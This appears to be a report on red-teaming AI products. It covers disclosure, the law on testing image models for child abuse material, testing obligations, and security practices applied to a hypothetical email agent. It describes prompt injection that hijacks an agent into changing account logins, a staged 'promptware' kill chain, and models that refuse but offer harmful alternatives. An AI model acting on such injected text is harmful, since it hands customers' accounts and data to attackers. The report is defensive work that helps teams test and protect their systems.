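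Coordinated disclosure doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. A central organisation would hold many of the most dangerous working jailbreaks, so thieves would have good reason to target it. Setting a publication date also assumes that a repair will make publication reasonably safe. When a jailbreak works on an open-weight model, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the working prompt may have to stay secret long after the developer has responded.

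### Telling the people affected

The card shop should tell the customer who reported the weakness what it found and what it changed. The people who were harmed are harder to reach, because they may not be customers. If the logs show that the shop posted two insulting cards, it owes an apology to the recipients, who have probably never used the assistant.

The victims of a prompt injection may be customers who don't know that anything happened. The shop can use its records to find out whose address books the assistant read and where it sent cards. The shop should then tell those customers what happened and when, which information was involved and whether they need to do anything. It can do this without publishing the text of the attack, which might still work on another company's assistant.

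## What does the law require of red teams, and what does it forbid?

In Britain and the United States, making a sexual image of a child can be a crime even if the only purpose was to test whether an AI model would produce one. Most other tests carry little legal risk for staff who have their company's permission, but outside testers face more. Few laws require red-teaming, and developers of the largest models have the clearest duties.

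Suppose a company is preparing to launch an app that illustrates bedtime stories, using an image model it licenses from another developer. The trust and safety lead wants to know whether anyone could get a sexual picture of a child out of it. If a tester tried this and succeeded, the tester would have made an illegal image.

### American law on abuse images

US federal law bans computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child in a sexual act, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child in one. A separate provision, section 1466A, covers obscene images whether or not the child exists. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a law firm's guide, explains that Congress limited it to obscene material because the Supreme Court had struck down a broader ban on virtual images in 2002. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

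Pfefferkorn (2024) discusses these constitutional limits on prosecution in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*. Some generated images may be legal because of them, but that doesn't help a red team much, since a tester can't know what an image will show until the model has made it.

Neither law has an exception for safety testing. A narrow defence covers someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but a proper test might produce hundreds. Online providers must also report apparent abuse material to a national clearing house, so a company could have to report material its own staff generated in testing.

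*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a legal analysis, found that developers, researchers and company representatives, as well as the person who types the prompt, could face criminal consequences when a model generates this material. The outcome may depend on the type of image, the company's moderation policies and the model's intended purpose.

### Britain's defence for authorised testers

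British law is at least as strict. The UK government acknowledges in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they want to test for this material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, warned in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that testers could commit an offence by accidentally producing an image.

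Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers make regulations giving authorised testers a defence. The testing must be to investigate whether someone built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, or whether a tool could be used to make it. Ministers can charge fees for an authorisation, attach conditions to it and withdraw it, and the regulations can make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine.

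Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the measure through the Lords, explained in a letter that the defence can extend beyond pictures of children to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming. The Act's list of offences doesn't include terrorism, so the defence wouldn't protect a team testing whether a chatbot will produce a terrorist manual.

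Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers create the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. A minister must then authorise each tester. In December 2026, a company therefore still needs to confirm that regulations are in force and that it holds an authorisation before it tests anything.

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool designed to generate abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In late August, the official text still listed this offence as not in force. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers.

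The bedtime-story company may never get an authorisation, because the government plans to authorise only a small number of organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Without one, the company would depend on tests by the model's developer or a charity. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) points out that the scheme permits tests but does not require them, and calls for compulsory assessment before release.

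### Testing without making the image

The AI Security Institute describes the methods most companies have had to use as indirect and imperfect. One is to test the safeguards separately from the image model. The bedtime-story company could disconnect the model and check whether its filter blocks a list of forbidden requests, so that any request the filter misses produces a log entry instead of a picture. A lawyer should approve the list first, because some written material about child abuse is also illegal.

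The company can also set a stricter rule than the law does. A bedtime-story app has no need for nudity, so the company could ban all sexual images and test the ban with requests about fictional adults. This could expose a weakness in the safeguards without anyone requesting a sexual image of a child. The model's developer can also check its training data against fingerprints of known abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation has more than three million of these fingerprints.

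None of these methods shows what the model would draw if a forbidden request got past the filter. A model that learned about children and about adult nudity from separate, legal pictures might still be able to combine them. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, recommends imitating offenders' real behavior while staying within the law, but the law rules out the most realistic test for this harm.

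The AI Security Institute and the child safety organisation Thorn (2025) published a voluntary protocol in December 2025 that covers the rest of a model's lifecycle, from training to hosting. It lists reliably detecting abuse material in training data and model outputs as an unsolved problem.

A team also needs a plan in case an illegal image appears by accident. Red-teamers normally save everything a model produces, but keeping this image in the attack log or sending it to an engineer could be a further offence. The tester should stop and contact a named person who has already taken legal advice on what to preserve, delete and report.

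### Outsiders who test without permission

The company can authorise its own staff and contractors to attack the app, but a university researcher who opens an account to see whether the app draws racist caricatures has no such permission.

The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that using permitted access for an improper purpose does not by itself count as exceeding it. The researcher is therefore unlikely to commit a computer crime by typing provocative requests into their own account, even if the app's terms forbid it. Using a prompt injection to read another customer's stories would be much riskier, because the researcher has no right to see them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also bans unauthorised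 access, and Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research.

Section 1201 of America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, adds another uncertainty. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked for an exemption for red-teaming that looks for harms other than security flaws. Boucher, an independent researcher, supported the request in a comment to the Copyright Office, arguing that the law discouraged people from reporting bias and non-consensual images. The exemption was refused in October 2024, largely because the Copyright Office thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own services, not from section 1201.

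Researchers are much more likely to have their accounts banned than to be prosecuted. A researcher who sends hundreds of forbidden requests looks much like an abuser, and may lose the account and perhaps the work that depended on it. Researchers who expect this may test only products whose owners have invited them.

### The case for a safe harbour

A legal safe harbour protects people who test in good faith and follow set rules. A company can offer part of this protection by promising not to sue testers or close their accounts. Only legislators can protect testers from criminal law, so no company's promise can make it legal to generate abuse images.

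Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports a Stanford proposal that Congress protect companies that test their models for this material. Riana Pfefferkorn, who works at Stanford, made the case again in the New York Times after Grok produced sexualised pictures of children. According to Newser's summary, she drew a comparison with computer security, where, after major hacks by Russian adversaries, the Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 of protecting good-faith researchers.

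That policy guides federal prosecutors, but it doesn't stop a company from suing. It covers security research, so it would fit a test for leaked customer data better than a test for racist caricatures.

A safe harbour makes testing possible for companies that want to do it. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blogger's response to Pfefferkorn, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI, Grok's developer, is very interested in making its model safer. The Grok case supports that doubt, since a legal test would have revealed the problem.

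Companies have reason to be cautious. If they promised never to ban a researcher, abusive users would claim to be researchers. Even an honest tester might obtain dangerous instructions or see other people's data, and the company can't waive those people's rights. Registering testers in advance and limiting them to test accounts would reduce these problems, but it would also let the company choose who examines it.

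In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Anthropic's open programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 gives outsiders another approved way to test, but it covers only cybersecurity.

### What developers of large models must test

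The EU has the clearest testing requirement. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

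The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with Article 55. Developers that sign it agree to test for risks in four areas: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks. In most cases they must use independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and they promise not to take legal action against outside evaluators who test in good faith and meet the code's conditions. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55.

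No general US federal law requires red-teaming. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of the largest models report their red-team results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements.

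These state laws have little to do with most trust and safety work. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that helps thousands of people harass their former partners could fall outside that definition.

The newest American commitments are voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

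An auditor could check only whether a company followed its own procedures, and never attack a model, so the accord's value for red-teaming will depend on what those standards require. The government also has means of influence besides voluntary commitments, such as the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 in June.

Britain relies on cooperation too. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in April 2026 that most AI should be regulated where people use it, and that the AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers to test their systems before release and names indirect prompt injection as a risk.

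### What companies that build on those models must test

Article 55 doesn't apply to the bedtime-story company merely because it uses a large model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Other laws apply because of what a product does, regardless of who made the model.

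| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, and search services | Assess the risk of illegal content, including before any significant change | Useful evidence, but not compulsory |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks yearly and before launching features likely to have a critical impact | One way to assess a new feature |
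| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and take steps to keep sexual images from known minors | Not specified |
| Texas AI law (HB 149) | Companies that develop or deploy AI systems | Avoid certain prohibited uses | Can support a defence if testing reveals a violation |

The Online Safety Act is probably the most important law for a trust and safety team with British users. If the bedtime-story app lets families share their pictures with other users, the company has to assess the risks before it adds an image generator. Ofcom's guidance lists product testing as evidence a company can use, and its 2024 discussion paper recommends red-teaming, but neither makes red-teaming a legal duty. A company that skipped red-teaming would still have to show that its assessment was "suitable and sufficient", which could be difficult if a simple request produced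 illegal pictures soon after launch.

The Online Safety Act has a gap for chatbots that don't let users share content or search the web. In February 2026 Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although it was investigating X. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content, according to *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. Until they do, the same image generator may be covered inside a social network but not as a standalone app.

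The EU's AI Act requires a model's developer to give companies that build on the model documentation of what it can and can't do. The bedtime-story company should ask for this before signing a contract, along with whatever the developer can share about its child-safety tests. The company would still have to test its own filters.

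## How far does this work need the skills of security engineering?

Anyone testing an AI feature that can take actions needs many security engineering skills to work out what an attacker could make the feature do and how to limit it. Those skills help much less in deciding whether an answer would harm its reader.

Suppose a company that delivers weekly vegetable boxes has an agent that reads and answers customers' emails. The agent can skip a delivery, change a delivery address and change the email address a customer uses to log in. Changing the login address is the most dangerous of these, because whoever controls that address can reset the password and take over the account.

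### Six security practices applied to one agent

The company could test the agent by sending it emails and reading its replies. Security engineers have older practices that find problems the replies don't show.

A security engineer would probably start by drawing a diagram of where data enters the system, which programs handle it and where it ends up. A trust boundary is any point on that diagram where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system. A customer's email crosses one. Customers also wrote the delivery notes in the company's database ("leave it behind the bins"), so the notes need the same suspicion, even though they look like the company's own data. Someone can also forge the sender's address on an email if the mail system doesn't check it. A reviewer who sees only the reply "Your new address is saved" can't tell whether the request came from the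 customer, a forger or a delivery note.

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. The company could remove the agent's ability to change login addresses and let it open only the account of the customer who wrote. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stricter version, still a research question, in which an agent receives a permission for one task and loses it as soon as the task ends. Reviewers can't detect excess access by reading the agent's replies, because it would answer a question about carrots the same way whether it could open one account or all of them. A list of approved actions doesn't protect the system if dangerous actions are on it. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, told Poireault that such lists had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

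In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Applying his principle to the agent means assuming that an attacker has read the system prompt and knows about every filter. Such knowledge helped attackers in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. If the company's testers don't know how its filter works, a week of harmless replies may only mean that they didn't find the way around it. Sending a confirmation link to the old login address before changing that address is better protection, because an attacker who knows all about the link may still be unable to open the customer's inbox.

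Engineers also layer defences. If three independent safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. But a classifier and the agent's own model may misread the same sentence and fail together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining these probabilistic controls with deterministic ones, which are limits in ordinary software that no wording can override. The confirmation link is one example. When the agent declines a malicious request, its reply doesn't show whether the first safeguard caught the attack or only the last.

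A useful log links every account change to the email that prompted it, the data the agent read and the version of the agent. If the agent changes a login address but mentions only carrots in its reply, staff can still find the change in the log. They can also use it to find other customers affected by the same attack. The log will contain private emails, so the company has to limit who can read it and how long it is kept.

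Finally, security teams rehearse incidents. The company could spend an hour practising its response to the agent handing 40 accounts to a stranger. Staff would have to switch the agent off, restore the old login addresses and write to the 40 customers. A rehearsal can reveal problems that testing the agent's replies would miss, such as the only person able to switch it off being on holiday. Fogel recommends joint incident response by safety and security teams, along with automatic ways to stop an agent, because an attack can unfold in minutes or hours.

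### The case for a single discipline

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) use overlaps like these to argue, in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of the red-teaming that computer security teams already do. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of the two is not imitating a real attacker.

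A review covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described planning before the exercise or scanning the system for weaknesses. Published papers can leave out what teams do in practice, but AI and security red teams have a lot to teach each other.

Sinha and colleagues particularly want AI teams to adopt rules of engagement, a written agreement on what testers may and may not attack and how they will report their findings. The vegetable company's rules might allow testers to take over test accounts but forbid them to email real customers.

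### Shared names for attacks

Three public catalogues give teams a common vocabulary. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy, last updated by the American standards agency in March 2025, defines attacks and sorts them by the type of AI system, its lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. It is most useful for writing threat models or contracts that other organisations will interpret the same way.

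OWASP publishes checklists for people who build products. Prompt injection comes first on the list for language models, as Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) note in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. A separate list for agents covers problems such as hijacked goals and misused tools. A product team can go through the relevant list in a design meeting before it has anything to test.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' goals at each stage of an attack on an AI system and the techniques they use. It is modelled on MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems. A company can use ATLAS labels to help compare its own findings with incidents elsewhere. Bullwinkel and colleagues use both catalogues at Microsoft because testing an AI product can reveal weaknesses to either kind of attack.

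If an email got the vegetable company's agent to change a stranger's login address, the security team could use NIST's taxonomy to identify the attack as indirect prompt injection. They could also find the problem in OWASP's list under "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than it needs and suggests limiting the agent's power as a repair. They could look up others' experience with the technique in ATLAS.

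Choosing a label still takes judgement. Microsoft's team put one test under "LLM Prompt Injection" and another under "LLM Jailbreak", although in both the user was simply getting a model to break its developer's rules. The catalogues are also much better at describing how an attack works than whom it hurts, and a trust and safety team can't use any of them to decide whether a joke amounts to harassment.

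### Prompt attacks as malware

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, take the comparison with security furthest. They argue that prompt injection has become a way of delivering malware, and call prompts that behave like malware "promptware". "Kill chain" is a security term for the stages of an attack, and defenders have a chance to stop the attack at each one. For each stage, the table adds a measure that would hinder it at the vegetable company.

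| Stage | Purpose | What would hinder it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access (prompt injection) | Get the attacker's text into what the model reads | Screening incoming email |
| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | Get the model to do what its training or instructions forbid | Training it to rank instructions |
| Reconnaissance | Find out what data and tools the application has | Giving the agent few of either |
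| Persistence | Keep the attacker's instructions active in later sessions | Keeping text from emails out of the agent's memory |
| Command and control | Send new instructions over time | Stopping the agent from fetching web pages |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other users, agents or applications | Keeping one customer's text out of messages to another |
| Actions on objective | Steal data, move money or do other harm | Confirming login changes through the old address |

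An attack can skip or merge stages. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and none involved more than five of the seven stages. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026.

Brodt and colleagues take this as evidence that the attacks are maturing into multistep campaigns. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because most of the cases were researchers' demonstrations and they chose prominent ones. The share of cases with four or more stages rose only from 58% to 71% after 2024, and the number of cases was small. Researchers may also have had more capable agents to attack.

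The stages are still useful for planning because they draw attention to what happens after an injection succeeds. A prompt injection can reach anything the agent's tools can, whereas an SQL injection usually threatens one database. A company that spends its whole budget on screening emails has defended against only the first stage.

Some of the borrowed terms fit badly. In ordinary security, privilege escalation gives an attacker access rights they didn't have. A jailbreak gives a model no new rights and only gets it to use abilities it already had, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge. The vegetable company's attacker might not need a jailbreak, since changing an address is part of the agent's normal job. Brodt and colleagues also consider the security impact of early attacks that made chatbots produce abuse or illegal instructions limited, but a trust and safety team whose chatbot had just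 abused a customer would disagree.

### Where the comparison fails

Ordinary security flaws usually behave the same way every time, whereas an attack on a model may work only once in many attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that even after a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers often don't know why it worked or what similar prompts would do. Engineers used to tracing a fault to a line of code have to learn to estimate how often an attack succeeds instead.

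Many of these weaknesses also have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that security engineers have faced this problem before. There is no general fix for Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, or for the insecure system that routes traffic between the internet's networks. Engineers block the known attacks, add layers of defense and make new attacks harder. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording an unfixable weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate entry under it, so that the weakness isn't marked as fixed when one attack is blocked. That is sensible advice, but unfixable flaws, which are exceptions in ordinary software, are normal in language models.

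Harm can also depend on who is asking. An answer that suits an adult may be dangerous for a child, whereas a leaked password is a leak whoever receives it. *MinorBench* (2025), a test of how models answer children, found that safety scores improved greatly only when the instructions said that the user was 12, which shows that the models could give safer answers but had lacked that context.

Sometimes nobody can say whether the system has a fault. Suppose a woman emails the vegetable company to change the address on her mother's account, because her mother is in hospital. If the agent agrees, it has let one person alter another's account, but if it refuses, the food goes to an empty house. A security engineer can make the software allow or refuse such requests, but choosing which it should do is a policy decision.

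### What engineers tend to miss

Suppose another customer has left an abusive partner who still knows her email password. He writes from her address to ask where the next box is going. The agent opens only her customer account, the log is complete and the message contains no injected instructions, but the agent tells him where she lives. Someone who has handled reports of domestic abuse would be much more likely to think of this case than someone looking for a way to break in.

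In child safety, for example, *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about early risks to children, such as an adult trying to win a child's trust or a child becoming dependent on a chatbot. Models wrote the prompts. A clinical psychologist and a child-safety practitioner reviewed the prompts in their own fields, and 30 parents judged responses in other categories.

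The share of prompts that drew unacceptable answers ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. Some models declined the request but then offered an alternative that was just as useful to an abuser. A test that checked only for refusals would have passed those answers. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, yet the model still failed 26% of the prompts in which a child used it in place of a therapist. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't ensure good judgement about a lonely child, so a team has to test for both.

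Three language models did the final grading, and Claude Opus 4.6's grades carried 70% of the weight, so the ranking may favour other Claude models. When two parents rated the same answer, they disagreed about a fifth of the time, so engineers can't expect every case to have a single correct answer.

Language and culture raise similar problems. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, explains that automated attackers lack the idioms and knowledge of local norms to write realistic prompts. Testers for *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators in the Global South, could mix local words into English sentences, as many people do every day. Models often misread such mixtures. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) points out that false rumours differ between cultures as well as languages, so translating an English test may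 not help, and someone has to know which rumours local people already half believe.

The gap varies by language. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 model safety training only in English, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the training carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Those languages are widely used and have plenty of text online, so the result is weak evidence of how well the training would carry over to Yoruba.

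*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* argues that red-teaming for stereotypes should involve the people they target, who know the bias from experience and have the most to lose from it.

The people who write tests rarely have such backgrounds. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of test prompts. All had trained in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red-teaming. Twenty saw the task as searching for prompts that succeed. Nineteen tested only single messages, although grooming and emotional dependence develop over many messages. Most were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so company teams may be more mixed. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most red-teamers employed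 by companies have limited knowledge of language, culture, law or ethics.

Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers in China whom they were trying to protect. Their answers were vague and ranged from teenagers to the customers of one company's shop. One interviewee compared the job to content moderation done in advance. If the comparison is right, the people with the most relevant experience may already work in a company's trust and safety team.

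### Who finds the flaws?

Contests show that people can break many systems without writing a program. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles hosted by Dreadnode, the security company where they work. People who typed their attacks by hand solved 47.6% of the puzzles they tried. On some puzzles that called for intuition, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times faster than those who used programs.

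Programming helped, though. People automated at least some of their attempts in only about 5% of cases, but they solved 69.5% of those. That comparison probably exaggerates the value of programming. The analysis automatically classed sessions of over 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual, so it partly compares persistent people with people who gave up early.

The average understates how much difficulty matters. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. A few skilled people also had an outsized influence on the results of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. A company can ask colleagues to find its easiest weaknesses, but it needs specialists to test whether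 a layered defence holds.

Specialists need not be very expensive. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, used seven expert testers for a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, 386 of which worked against at least one model.

All these contests favour people who think like engineers, because the organisers decided beforehand what counted as a success and software could check it. Players win by extracting a secret word, but get no credit for noticing that the agent has told a violent man where his former partner lives. CAREBench shows that other expertise helps in defining harms, but it didn't compare what engineers and child-safety specialists find. None of these studies gave both groups the same product to test, so the evidence supports using both but doesn't show how many of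 each a company needs.

### Dividing the work

The trust and safety team can lead the work and call in security engineers when needed. This suits a chatbot that only answers questions, since most of its likely harms are in the answers. The arrangement is a poor fit for the vegetable company's agent, because the most serious mistake would be a permission somebody granted before testing began.

If security leads instead, the team will probably give the permissions proper attention but may treat a cruel reply as a minor fault because no data leaked. Sinha and colleagues propose a merged team, which avoids handing problems back and forth. They would still bring in psychologists, sociologists or virologists when the harm calls for it. Opponents of merging fear that rules made for ordinary software would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

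For most companies that already have a security team and a trust and safety team, the easiest improvement is to keep the teams separate but have them share one test plan, one list of findings and one incident plan. Each finding needs a named owner. Otherwise, neither team will deal with the abusive partner's email, because one will consider it "not a vulnerability" and the other "an account problem".

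| Team | What it should decide or build | Skills it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Which harms matter, how serious each is, and what to tell the people affected | Policy writing, experience of abuse cases, relevant languages, and enough technical knowledge to read a data-flow diagram and a tool log |
| Security | What the agent can reach, how to confirm risky actions, and how to stop it | Threat modelling, access control, incident response, and comfort with systems that fail only some of the time |
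| Model | Training, classifiers, and measuring how often each failure happens | Machine learning, experiment design, and the ability to turn a written policy into a fair test |

A company that rents its model has no model team. The Frontier Model Forum expects the developer to work on resistance to prompt injection, and the customer to control access, monitor the agent and keep logs. The vegetable company therefore needs a contact at its model supplier, and an engineer who can run the same test several hundred times and count the failures.

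A trust and safety specialist can be useful here without learning to write attack software. A security engineer could teach them the basic questions to ask about an agent's access in an afternoon. Teaching the engineer what a moderator learns from years of abuse reports would take much longer, so the company should involve a moderator in writing the threat model.
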